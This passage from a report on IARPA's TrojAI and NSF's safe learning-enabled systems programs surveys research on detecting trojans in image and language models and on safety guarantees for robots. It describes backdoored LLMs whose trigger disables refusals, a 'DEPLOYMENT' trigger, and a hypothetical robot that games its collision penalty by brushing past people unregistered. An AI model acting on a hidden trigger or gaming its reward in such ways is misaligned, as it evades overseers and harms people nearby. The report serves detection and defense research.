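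Other methods start from a known bad behavior and look for its trigger. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for steering vectors that made a model give a known response, then checked which autoencoder features those vectors resembled. Steering vectors are lists of numbers that change a model's behavior when added to its activations. In a model that refused to answer anything about fruit, the vectors resembled fruit features. The method also worked in a blind test in which one researcher planted a trigger involving astrology and another identified it. It failed in more realistic cases, such as a model trained on a false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers found vectors that produced the warning about bananas, but these did not resemble any peanut feature.

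In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested several methods for finding trojans on models with up to 70 billion parameters, some of which had trojans that stopped them from refusing harmful requests. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to refusal, but this direction was too similar in clean and trojaned models to serve as a detector. Two methods that searched for effective prompts found general ways around the model's refusals but never the planted trigger. A third method measured how sharply each candidate word disturbed the weights involved in refusal and recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The abstract of their paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the trojan.

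A partial clue may also help an auditor. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. None of the phrases activated the trojan, but they would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

### Redrawing triggers for human viewers

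Trigger inversion can recover a working trigger from an image model, but the trigger may look like a colorful smudge to a person. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD) to make such triggers recognizable. FEUD first searches for a patch that makes the model choose the attacker's class, while penalizing noise and resemblance to that class. A second model then describes the patch in words, and an image generator redraws the patch guided by that description.

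The institute entered FEUD in a public contest that Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The organizers had planted 16 trojans in an image classifier and disclosed 12 of them to the entrants. For each of the 12, they showed the entrants' images or captions to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options and would be right 12.5% of the time by guessing.

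| Kind of trigger | People who recognized FEUD's version | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch added to the picture | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Object in the scene | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

FEUD had the second-best average of the four featured entries, but it did no better than guessing on styles. This is understandable because its designers built it mainly for patches. The other entries also struggled with styles.

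The failures can be misleading, because the image generator makes a bad estimate look like a real object. The trojan with the jaguar style made the classifier label images as a vizsla, a breed of dog, and FEUD described its trigger as a dog standing in the grass. FEUD had apparently recovered the attacker's target class instead of the trigger. Only 3% of people identified the apple trigger, which FEUD described as a blue and green object in someone's hands.

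The entrants also tried to guess the other four triggers, and FEUD's team got three right. The two teams that got all four compared the trojaned classifier with a clean one, which TrojAI's rules did not allow.

### Was TrojAI an interpretability program?

Interpretability was a small part of TrojAI. The attention, autoencoder, probe and FEUD studies take up about 30 of the final report's 360 pages, and the test teams did all four. The research teams used explanations of a model's internals when they improved detection, as in San Diego's last-layer test and Ex-Ray. But a team could also get a top score from weight statistics that nobody could explain.

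By the end, TrojAI's leaders wanted more explanation than they had originally asked for. In the final report, Reese and colleagues call for methods whose findings human operators can understand, because an explanation can guide repairs and the design of better defenses.

TrojAI's public models may turn out to be more useful to interpretability researchers than its experiments. Explanations of a neural network are usually hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. The people who plant a trojan do know it, and Casper and colleagues gave this as a reason for building their contest around trojans. Researchers can use TrojAI's models in the same way to test whether a new method finds the real cause of a model's behavior.

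## What did NSF ask for, and what part did philanthropy play?

NSF asked researchers to define exactly what safety would mean for an AI system, and then show that the system met the definition. It planned to spend $20 million on this work. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures contributed $5 million and could watch NSF choose the projects, but had no vote.

### Safety as a claim about the whole system

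The National Science Foundation wanted what it called an end-to-end guarantee, a claim about the complete system rather than a score on a fixed test set, backed by mathematical proof or by analysis that experiments confirm. A neural network that recognizes people in camera images 99% of the time may be safe enough in a slow robot but dangerous in one that takes a long time to stop, so the network's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the robot is safe.

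NSF thought it might be impossible to guarantee safety for every possible input, so applicants could instead describe the conditions in which the system would operate, generate test data systematically from those conditions, and show that the system was safe in them. The conditions had to be realistic but "appropriately pessimistic". For a self-driving car, these would presumably include fog and a dirty camera lens. NSF also wanted better ways to notice unexpected hazards and odd behavior after deployment, since nobody can list every condition in advance.

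Each proposal needed four labeled sections, and NSF would return it without review if any was missing. The table illustrates each section with a hypothetical warehouse robot.

| Section | What NSF asked for | Warehouse robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Components | The parts of the system and why they suit it | A neural network estimates the distance to the nearest person, and ordinary software applies the brakes |
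| Rationale | The safety claim in plain language, and why it matters | In at least 99.9% of encounters, the robot stops before it reaches a person walking toward it |
| Safety plan | Assumptions about the environment, and a technique for establishing how far the system meets the claim | People walk no faster than 1.5 meters per second; software generates test scenes and measures the network's errors |
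| Validation | Rigorous tests of the technique by simulation, prototyping and use in an actual system, which could be a small-scale one | Simulated encounters, then trials with a real robot and a moving dummy |

Suppose the robot travels at 2 meters per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react, and then slows by 2 meters per second each second. It covers 0.6 meters before braking and 1 meter while braking. In those 1.3 seconds, a person walking toward it covers up to 1.95 meters, so the robot has to react when the person is at least 3.55 meters away. If the network overestimates the distance by no more than 0.5 meters in 99.9% of encounters, the robot can meet the claim despite those errors by reacting when the estimated distance is 4.05 meters.

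About 3,000 independent test encounters without a larger error would support the 99.9% figure with 95% confidence. This holds only if the test encounters resemble real ones, and the guarantee doesn't cover a person who runs. Applicants had to state such assumptions, so a reviewer could judge whether they were reasonable.

NSF would consider the program a success if developers of future systems could explain informally why a system is safe to deploy in an unpredictable environment, and then back the explanation with rigorous evidence. This goal has no numerical target or deadline, and meeting it depends on developers outside the program. IARPA, by contrast, could check a TrojAI detector against its target after every round.

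NSF's call covered general-purpose models as well as robots and vehicles, but the approach suits chatbots less well because safety claims about them are much harder to make precise. An engineer can write a formula for a drone staying below the ceiling, but nobody has a good formula for a harmful answer. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting of the program's grant holders and other researchers, describes safety as less well defined for chatbots and medical recommendations. It adds that formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, is hard to apply to large models. Most of the grant holders came from formal methods, control theory or research on computer-controlled machines, where precise safety claims are familiar.

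### The sentence on internal logic

NSF's one sentence on interpretability said that "in some instances" safety "may" call for "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic" of a model. NSF said without qualification that safety requires resilience to unknown hazards, and therefore better monitoring. None of the four required sections had to include a study of a model's internals, so the warehouse proposal could satisfy all of them while treating the camera network as a black box.

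*$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* announced the call on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, but quoted the phrase without "may" or "in some instances". The post correctly said interpretability researchers could apply, but someone who read only the post might have thought interpretability was more central to the program than it was. The sentence containing the phrase in NSF's call also invited methods for improving a system's performance by directly changing its internal logic.

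### What NSF left out

NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance. A more accurate pedestrian detector, for example, would probably prevent some collisions, but developers already have commercial reasons to build one. NSF also excluded projects that applied existing methods without addressing issues such as rare events, uncertainty or changing conditions.

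Readers disagreed about how much research this ruled out. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* described it as ruling out research with "high capabilities externalities", meaning safety research that also makes AI more powerful as a side effect. A commenter replied that it ruled out only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on standard measures. On this reading, a tool for understanding models could still qualify even if it proved more useful for making systems powerful than for making them safe. The commenter's reading fits the text better, because NSF judged projects on how they would improve safety and did not ask applicants to consider other uses of their results.

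NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which ruled out TrojAI's entire subject. NSF gave no reason, but it may have wanted to avoid overlap with its existing security program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. It had already directed some privacy research to that program in a 2021 call on fairness in AI.

The warehouse robot can illustrate the difference between the two programs:

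- **A case for TrojAI.** The contractor that trained the camera network planted a trojan, so the network overlooks anyone wearing an orange triangle. TrojAI paid for software to detect this. NSF would have rejected the same project because it involves an attacker.
- **A case for NSF.** The robot learns by trial and error, with a reward for fast deliveries and a penalty whenever its bumper registers a collision. It learns to brush past people at an angle that the bumper doesn't register. Nobody planted this behavior. The robot is competently pursuing an objective its designers did not intend, which NSF named as a kind of failure. TrojAI would have counted the model as clean.
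- **A case for neither.** An intruder studies an untampered camera network and designs a shirt pattern that makes it overlook the wearer. NSF's exclusion applies because there is an attacker. The weakness is a natural trojan, and TrojAI's scoring would have treated an alarm about it as an error.

Jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that a chatbot ignores its safety rules, also fell outside both programs, because the user is an adversary and nobody has to plant anything in the model.

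In practice, research on accidents and research on attacks use many of the same methods. Engineers often simulate an opponent to find a system's worst failures, and NSF's first awards included a University of Virginia project on "adversarial" driving scenarios. At the 2025 workshop, one of four discussion groups covered attacks and defenses. The group called for more research on data poisoning, including poisoning that makes a robot misbehave when it receives a special signal, and considered interpretability as a possible defense. Many researchers at the workshop came from outside the program, so the discussion doesn't mean that NSF had dropped its exclusion.

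### The budget and the $5 million

NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over up to three years, and Synergy projects could receive larger grants of up to $1.5 million over up to four years. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF expected to fund up to five Foundation and four Synergy projects at each deadline, which would cost $10 million if every project received the maximum.

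US universities and nonprofit research organizations could submit proposals, but companies could not. A researcher could join only one proposal per deadline.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures each list a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. Open Philanthropy lists it under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates it April 2023. These are two records of one grant, so the private contribution was $5 million, which Good Ventures provided on Open Philanthropy's advice. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* explains that its staff investigate and recommend grants, which other bodies then award, most commonly the Good Ventures Foundation. Good Ventures had no employees and relied on those recommendations. Good Ventures notes that grants recommended by Open Philanthropy generally appear in both databases.

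Open Philanthropy's $5 million grant was probably part of the program's $20 million. NSF said it would invest a total of $20 million in proposals under the call, and the Alignment Forum post thanked Open Philanthropy for funding "a portion". If the grant was included in that total, private money covered a quarter of the program and NSF paid $15 million. If it came on top of NSF's $20 million, private money covered a fifth of the $25 million total.

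### What the funders could see

NSF ran the peer review and made the awards. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and see information about the proposals, the panels' summaries, and individual reviews with the reviewers' names removed. They also receive the annual and final reports from funded projects. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support.

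These terms gave the philanthropies more access to the selection process than Amazon had in NSF's program on fairness in AI, which Amazon co-funded. But Amazon had more power over projects after the awards, because it paid researchers through its own agreements. The Amazon column describes the 2021 call.

| | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could observe the review | Yes | No |
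| Information about proposals | Proposal information, unattributed reviews and panel summaries | Overall counts, plus names and budgets for selected projects |
| Received NSF's project reports | Yes | No |
| How the money reached researchers | Through NSF grants | Through a contract or gift from Amazon |
| Could require its own reports and site visits | No such provision | Yes |
| Received a license to inventions | No such provision | Yes, alongside NSF |

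### Did the money steer public science?

The Amazon partnership drew criticism when NSF announced it. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reports that Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argued that organizations working to make AI fair must be publicly funded, subject to peer review and open to public scrutiny. He worried that technology companies were trying to shape the rules for their own products. NSF replied that Amazon would play no part in selecting proposals and that the research would produce public tools, data and papers.

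Benkler's objection applies less directly to a foundation than to a company whose products the research might affect. But a foundation can also have strong views about which problems matter, and Open Philanthropy was already funding work on the risks of advanced AI. Its main opportunity to influence NSF came during the year of negotiation before the call for proposals. The Alignment Forum post described Open Philanthropy's support as "essential to creating this opportunity". If the $5 million was part of the budget, it helped direct three times as much public money to a subject the foundation had chosen to support.

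Because the funders had access to the review, applicants also knew that a major private funder in their field might see their ideas, including ideas that NSF rejected. Some may have written their proposals with that in mind, and others may have stayed away. GovTech reported a similar worry about the Amazon program, that researchers unwilling to take the company's money would not apply to a public program well suited to their work. Open Philanthropy also had critics, partly because, as The Next Web notes, its founders and early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Grant holders had to acknowledge the private funders in their publications, so a researcher who objected to those funders could not take only NSF's share of the money.

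However, NSF's rules made it difficult for the funders to favor particular projects. The funders had no vote, could not see which reviewer had written what, and could not place their own staff on a research team. They also had no separate contract with the researchers that would let them change a project later. The grant holders' backgrounds are some evidence that the rules worked, since a funder choosing projects mainly for their relevance to advanced AI would probably not have picked so many specialists in control theory and formal methods.

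Philanthropies have good reasons to accept these limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report* describes a September 2025 meeting between NSF and 27 philanthropic organizations. The philanthropies valued NSF's peer review, scale and credibility, and participants saw joint calls for proposals as a way to signal shared priorities. A funder trying to draw established academics into a small field may gain more from NSF's name on the call than from control over individual grants.

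The rules therefore do a lot to prevent private funders from picking the winners, but almost nothing to prevent them from influencing the subject of the competition. That influence is not necessarily improper, since NSF had to agree to the subject, provide most of the money and publish the terms, and any qualified US university could compete. But NSF could no longer spend its $15 million or $20 million on other research, which may have had no private backer to argue for it.

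## What did the NSF grants fund, and what have they produced?

The NSF grants mainly funded research on robots, vehicles and other computer-controlled machines. Of 14 projects with published descriptions, two are about generative AI, and none clearly proposes to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. Most of the descriptions date from the start of the grants, so they are better evidence of what the researchers planned than of what they found.

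### The awards

In October 2023, the National Science Foundation announced 11 first-round projects, two more than the nine it had planned. Their grants total $10.9 million, which matches eight Foundation grants and three Synergy grants at their maximum sizes, although other combinations are possible.

The second round followed the January 2024 deadline. NSF does not seem to have announced a total for it, but scattered records show at least four projects. Three have published descriptions, from the University of New Hampshire, Purdue University, and Cornell University with Georgia Tech. The fourth belongs to the University of Southern California. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges grant 2417075, whose first two digits show that it dates from fiscal year 2024. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy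 from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* lists an award of $1,499,417, just under the Synergy limit. This is the only second-round amount found for this report.

The table sorts the 14 projects by main approach.

| Main approach | Institutions | What the project set out to do | Round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control and robotics | Illinois, South Carolina | Let a machine learn and adapt while it stays within guaranteed limits | 1 |
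| Control and robotics | Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Feed surprises met in use back into a robot's design | 1 |
| Control and robotics | Princeton | Monitor a robot continuously and intervene when necessary | 1 |
| Control and robotics | Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Keep power systems safe during rare events | 1 |
| Control and robotics | Cornell, Georgia Tech | Combine two kinds of learning and monitor for unsafe behavior | 2 |
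| Control and robotics | New Hampshire | Teach household robots safely by demonstration | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Give learning agents safety guarantees | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Pennsylvania | Combine learning by reward with precise safety rules | 1 |
| Testing | Virginia | Generate rare but realistic driving scenarios that cause failures | 1 |
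| Testing | Purdue | Find and repair faults across a vehicle's software modules | 2 |
| Formal verification | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Prove or measure the safety of a system with neural networks | 1 |
| Uncertainty estimates | Wisconsin–Madison | Detect data unlike the training data | 1 |
| Generative models | Harvard | Build checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT | 1 |
| Generative models | UCLA, Illinois | Verify and enforce limits on models that generate sequences | 1 |

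Some projects could go in more than one row. The University of Pennsylvania's reinforcement learning project also uses uncertainty estimates, for example, and the UCLA and Illinois project also involves verification. Still, ten of the 14 projects are mainly about robots, vehicles or power grids.

### How many projects look inside a model?

NSF's call invited research on the internal logic of models as one option among several. But of 14 funded projects, none proposed in its summary or abstract to examine a neural network's weights or activations to explain what the network does.

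A looser rule would count any method that needs access to the weights. It would add the Nebraska and Augusta project, which checks neural networks mathematically, and probably the UCLA and Illinois project. These methods use the weights to put limits on what a network can do, but they don't necessarily explain its behavior.

Purdue's project is the hardest to classify. *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, a copy of the award record on the research website CPS-VO, describes testing that uses knowledge of how a vehicle works inside. Here that mostly means the connections between software modules. For example, the vision module might report a cyclist half a second late, while the planning module treats every report as current. At 10 meters per second, the car would then be five meters closer to the cyclist than the planning module calculates, even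 if each module had passed its own tests. Finding such a fault requires tracing information between modules, but not interpreting the vision module's neural network.

The strict count could miss some work because NSF summarized most first-round projects in a sentence or two, and researchers often change direction after they get a grant. Wisconsin's project is about recognizing unfamiliar data, and several standard methods for doing that read a network's activations.

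The workshop that NSF's grant holders attended in February 2025 offers an independent check. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes most grant holders across both rounds as specialists in control theory, formal methods or computer-controlled machines. The second-round projects missing from the table are therefore unlikely to include a large group of interpretability researchers. The organizers also invited outside researchers in machine learning theory and natural language processing to bring in other perspectives, which suggests that the program had few such researchers of its own.

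It's unclear from the count why the program funded so little interpretability research. NSF doesn't publish rejected proposals, so there is no public record of whether interpretability researchers applied and were rejected or didn't apply.

### Limits on a learned controller

A controller is the part of a machine that determines how it moves. For a conventional controller, engineers can often prove that once the machine is in a safe region, it will stay there. Alur and colleagues note that learned components, such as a neural network that interprets camera images, are much harder to include in such a proof.

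The Illinois and South Carolina project tries to keep the proof by surrounding the learned component with something simpler. A "tube" is a region around the planned path that the machine cannot leave. Take a drone that wind pushes sideways at up to 0.6 meters per second. Its controller pushes it back toward the path at a speed equal to twice the distance *e* it has strayed. In the worst case, the distance therefore changes at a rate of

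0.6 − 2*e*.

At 0.3 meters from the path, the correction cancels the strongest wind, so a drone that starts on the path never drifts farther than that. If the drone extends 0.2 meters from its center, a path at least 0.5 meters from every wall is safe.

Learning can make the tube narrower. If a neural network predicts the wind and the controller cancels all but 0.2 meters per second of it, the drone strays by at most 0.1 meters. It can then fly through a gap 0.6 meters wide instead of 1 meter. This guarantee holds only if the network's prediction error stays within a limit, which it may exceed in unfamiliar weather.

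The researchers therefore planned what the National Science Foundation calls "Data-enabled Simplex". Simplex is an established design in which a monitor can switch control from a capable but unproven component to a simple, trusted one. In a University of Illinois article about the project, Tucker describes switching between learned components and high-assurance ones.

The monitor has to act early. If the drone is 0.1 meters off its path when the network stops helping, and would hit a wall at 0.2 meters off, the worst wind would push it into the wall in about 0.35 seconds. The system has to detect the problem and switch to the fallback within that time, so the safety proof now depends partly on the monitor. Princeton's project, a vision-based supervisor for self-driving cars and home robots, would have a similar problem because the supervisor has to detect danger from camera images.

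The Pennsylvania and Berkeley researchers expect that they won't predict every hazard a robot will meet. In *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023), lead investigator Nikolai Matni describes a loop between design and use. During design, the researchers train the robot on hazards they can predict, including the worst ones. During use, the robot is meant to monitor for conditions outside its training, stay safe in them and collect data about them for the next design.

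Matni also wanted a way to measure which data are most useful for safety. A four-legged robot learns little about slipping from thousands of steps on flat ground, and data from a single slip on oil may be more useful than all of them. According to the GRASP Lab's *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, the design phase aims at systems that are provably robust to predictable hazards. Learning to handle unpredictable ones takes experience, and Matni said "I'm okay with losing a few robots" to get it. That is reasonable for search-and-rescue robots on a test course, where the team planned to try its methods, but the operator of a power grid or a hospital could not accept similar losses.

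The Cornell and Georgia Tech project covers two kinds of learning. A model-based system learns how its surroundings respond and uses that knowledge to plan, while a model-free system learns directly which actions work. In *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025) proposed safety methods for each kind and for the two working together. One aim was learning that settles within a time the designers choose in advance. Many ordinary controllers are only guaranteed to keep getting closer to the target, which is a problem if a car has to be back in its lane before the next bend. The researchers planned to test the methods with robotic cars in a scale-model city and with people in a virtual reality driving simulator. The project promises high confidence in safety rather than certainty, according to its award record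 (CPS-VO, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*).

### Learning from rewards and from people

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually learns to maximize its average reward, which can lead it to accept a small risk of disaster. Suppose a delivery robot always earns 10 points on a slow route. On a fast route, it earns 12 points on 99% of trips and loses 150 on the other 1%, when it hits something. The fast route averages 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 150, or 10.38 points, so an ordinary agent chooses it.

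Distributional reinforcement learning, the basis of the Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State project, estimates the whole range of possible rewards and their probabilities. An agent can then compare the worst 5% of trips on each route. On the fast route, a fifth of those trips end in a collision and the others earn 12, for an average of −20.4. The slow route still averages 10, so the cautious agent takes it. But the agent has to estimate the 1% chance of a collision correctly, and it has the least data on rare events. Better estimates of rare losses therefore don't amount to the guarantee the project set out to provide.

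New Hampshire's project trains robots with human examples instead of rewards. *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* (Begum, Arthanat and LaRoche, 2025) describes robots intended to help older people with tasks such as clearing the breakfast table or turning off the stove. The robot's upper layer chooses a task using conventional, hand-coded planning. Learning is more useful for the physical skills, which are hard to program by hand.

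Begum and colleagues point out that a policy learned by imitation "has no notion of safety". A person who demonstrates how to carry a cup shows the robot one good way to do it but rarely shows how to recover from a mistake. If the robot has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step, it has about a 39% chance of doing so within 50 steps. Once it leaves the path, it has no example to follow. The team includes specialists in technology for older people and in exercise science, so it can study safety in terms of how the robot's users move.

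### A guarantee from past errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. The paper by Lindemann and colleagues surveys how it is used to verify and control autonomous systems. The paper is a confirmed product of the program, since its acknowledgments name the University of Southern California's grant and grant 2331880. The second grant supported George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania and is probably the one he shares with Matni.

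The method needs some test runs that resemble the real conditions. For example, a robot might predict where a pedestrian will be one second later in 19 runs and record how far off each prediction was. Suppose the two largest errors are 0.60 and 0.42 meters. If the robot then draws a circle around each new prediction with a radius of 0.42 meters, the second-largest error, the pedestrian will be inside it with a probability of at least 90%.

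The reason is a simple matter of ranking. With the next prediction, there are 20 errors, and if the conditions haven't changed, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the order. It exceeds 0.42 meters only if it is the largest or second largest of the 20, which has a probability of 2/20. In general, with *n* past errors and an allowed failure rate δ, the limit is the error at position

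⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

when the errors run from smallest to largest. The brackets mean rounding up. Here, 20 × 0.9 gives position 18.

The method works however complicated the prediction program is, because the calculation uses only the program's errors. It can also check whether a complete system follows a rule, without examining any neural networks inside it. If a robot must stay at least a meter from people, the safety margin of a run is the robot's closest distance to a person minus one meter. If the smallest margin in 99 simulated runs is 0.2 meters, the chance that the next run has a smaller margin is at most 1%.

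A robot usually needs predictions for several moments ahead. For ten moments, it could calculate ten separate limits, each with a 1% failure rate, which gives at least a 90% chance that all ten hold. This takes at least 99 runs. It could instead record only the largest of the ten errors in each run and calculate one limit from those. Nine runs are then enough for a 90% guarantee, but the circles may be larger than necessary at the early moments.

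The guarantee also holds only on average over all the sets of test runs that the engineers might have collected, and any one set may have been unusually favorable. The table compares the smallest number of runs needed for the guarantee with the number needed for 95% confidence in the true failure rate. Both use the largest error as the limit.

| Allowed failure rate | Runs for a conformal guarantee | Chance that the true rate is higher | Runs to reduce that chance to 5% |
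| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 39% | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 37% | 2,995 |

The last row applies to the warehouse robot that had to stop in time in 99.9% of encounters. With 999 test encounters, its engineers would have a conformal guarantee but little confidence that this particular robot meets the 99.9% requirement.

A bigger problem is that conditions change between testing and use. If no event's probability changes by more than five percentage points, a 90% guarantee becomes an 85% one. But engineers rarely know how large the change is, and the robot itself can cause it. When it steers around pedestrians' predicted positions, they may respond by walking differently from those in the test runs. An attack can be worse, because test runs without a trojan's trigger would give a sabotaged network the same guarantee as a clean one, and the guarantee would fail whenever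 the attacker used the trigger.

It is hard to say how much of the paper NSF's program paid for, because the acknowledgments also list other NSF grants, the Air Force and several companies, including Toyota, Siemens, Amazon and Airbus. The paper appeared in September 2024, about when the second-round grants were starting, so the Southern California grant probably paid for little of the underlying research. The University of Pennsylvania's other project applies conformal methods to reinforcement learning. In a companion article, Mallon places it in the Synergy category.

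### Unfamiliar inputs

A neural network may give no sign that conditions have changed. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) illustrates this with a frame from a video of a Tesla that nearly hit a train. A model trained on driving scenes labels an object it has never encountered as a billboard, with 95% confidence, and treats it as safe to pass.

The confidence is misleading because of how most classifiers calculate it. The network gives each class a score *z*, and the confidence in a class is e^*z* divided by the total of e^*z* over all classes. Scores of 5 for a billboard, 1.5 for a pedestrian and 1 for a car give 95% for the billboard. Scores of −5, −8.5 and −9 also give 95%, because only the differences between scores affect the result. In the second case, the network has detected little evidence for any class, but the calculation still divides 100% among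 the classes the network was trained on.

One established remedy is to check the total before dividing by it. The total is about 156 for the first set of scores and 0.007 for the second, and a low total can be a sign that the object is unfamiliar. This doesn't always work, because an unfamiliar object can happen to produce high scores. The Wisconsin researchers aimed to develop new training methods that would make a model better at recognizing unfamiliar data. In their slides, they extend the problem to language models that also process images.

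### Proving what a network can do

Formal verification is meant to cover every input in a given range, including untested ones. For example, engineers might want to prove that a small network's output never exceeds 1.5. The network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, and its output is the sum of two neurons, which compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*).

The quickest method follows the range of each number through the network. Each of the two neurons can produce anything from 0 to 1, so their sum appears to lie between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active together. A more careful method splits the inputs into those above and below zero, calculates the output for each part, and proves the claim. But every neuron that might be on or off can double the number of parts, so 40 such neurons could create about a trillion.

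The Nebraska and Augusta researchers planned to add probabilities. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* distinguishes yes-or-no verdicts from numerical measures of safety. For the small network, the answer to "Does the output always stay below 0.9?" is no. But if every input between −1 and 1 is equally likely, the output has a 90% probability of staying below 0.9. Few complex systems can pass a test that allows no exceptions, so for a car's brakes, the probability is more useful than the verdict alone.

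The researchers also planned a notation for rules about behavior over time, such as "whenever an obstacle appears, the car stops within two seconds". A copy of the award record on FindGrants, a site for grant applicants, describes tests with small autonomous race cars. The methods would have to track how several neural networks and the physical car affect one another, which is much harder than checking one network.

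Language models make the problem of scale much worse. A model that chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token replies. Small risks also add up. If a model has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each token, it has only a 37% chance of producing 1,000 tokens without breaking the rule.

Both generative AI projects aimed to combine analysis of the model with some form of enforcement. UCLA and Illinois proposed algorithms that assess a model's safety in different scenarios and provide assurance about its behavior in critical situations. Harvard proposed deployment methods with theoretical assurances that a model won't stray from its intended behavior. Enforcement is easier than proving something about the model, because a separate program can check a reply and block it. Such a program can reliably enforce a rule such as "never output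 a string of 16 digits", but not one as vague as "give no harmful advice". NSF published these project descriptions at the start of the grants, and they describe aims rather than results.

### The agenda of the 2025 workshop

Participants in the workshop at the University of Pennsylvania discussed how to define safety, and they used "safe" in at least three ways. A system can be safe because it stays out of bad states, as when a car never exceeds the speed limit, or because it withstands an adversary. It can also be safe for the people around it, who need to understand what it will do and where its limits are.

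The last meaning gives interpretability a larger role than NSF's call did. Alur and colleagues write that a model that predicts correctly for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. For example, a medical model might recognize a disease only because the sickest patients in its training data were scanned on one hospital's machine. Tests with more scans from that hospital would not reveal the mistake, and conformal prediction would give the model a good guarantee on those scans. To find the mistake, someone would have to learn which features of the scans the model relies on, or test it on data from elsewhere.

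Participants also compared types of guarantee. A worst-case proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, but it may be impossible to calculate for a large model. If the assumed worst case is too extreme, the system may become so cautious that it is less safe. For example, a car might brake hard on a highway at every shadow. A statistical guarantee scales better but can miss rare failures. Monitoring during use catches some of those, but a monitor usually has no correct answer to compare with the model's. Hospitals have a further difficulty, because each new patient may differ from everyone in the training data.

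Alur and colleagues leave open what role interpretability can play in defending language models against attacks. They suggest identifying circuits, which are groups of connected parts of a network that together carry out some function. Knowing which circuit produces a harmful behavior could help defenders work out which inputs activate it, but publishing that knowledge could also help attackers design more precise attacks.

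The benefit could be limited because findings about one model may not apply to another. The same problem appeared in TrojAI's experiments, where a probe trained on one trojan could not find an unknown trojan in another model. Some studies also cover only toy examples. The need for interpretability experts could limit the benefit too, since the people who know most about an application, such as doctors or engineers, usually can't use the tools.

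The agenda also covers newer systems, including agents, groups of cooperating agents, and reasoning models. Participants wanted shared benchmarks and simulators for agents and robots, so that a group without a particular robot could still test its methods. Alur and colleagues argue that government should fund such research because companies struggle to make money from safety. They were describing what a future program might support, and many of them could expect to apply to it.

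### The grants in 2026

Several projects were due to continue beyond 2026. The Augusta and Nebraska project is due to end in July 2027, the Purdue project and the Cornell and Georgia Tech project in September 2027, and the New Hampshire project in August 2028. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* lists a $750,000 share of its project, running from October 2023 to September 2027, and listed the project as active in April 2026. Three-year grants that began in October 2023 would have ended in September 2026 unless NSF extended them.

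NSF canceled many grants early in 2025, so an end date doesn't prove that a grant ran until then. It terminated grants at Harvard and suspended others at UCLA, and both universities have generative AI projects in the program. Courts later ordered the funding restored, but it is unclear whether either project lost money in the meantime. The Nebraska and Augusta project has a new award number from fiscal year 2026, 2612141, so NSF probably reissued part of that grant after a researcher changed universities.

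No third call appears to have followed. In 2025, Alur and colleagues referred to the "first two iterations" of the call, which suggests they thought there might be more. By May 2026, NSF had marked the program's page as archived, and it listed no later deadline.

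## Did the programs come from national AI strategy plans or from the agencies?

The programs appear to have come from the agencies and, in NSF's case, also from a philanthropic funder. Nobody who started either program is known to have credited a national strategy plan, although the plans covered both programs' subjects in general terms and federal officials later listed both programs as progress under the plans. Officials from IARPA and NSF led the writing of the first plan, so the agencies and the plans were not entirely separate.

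### What would show that a plan caused a program

Four things would support the claim that a plan caused a program:

- The plan came first.
- The program's own documents cite it.
- It brought money or staff to the program.
- The people who started the program give it as a reason.

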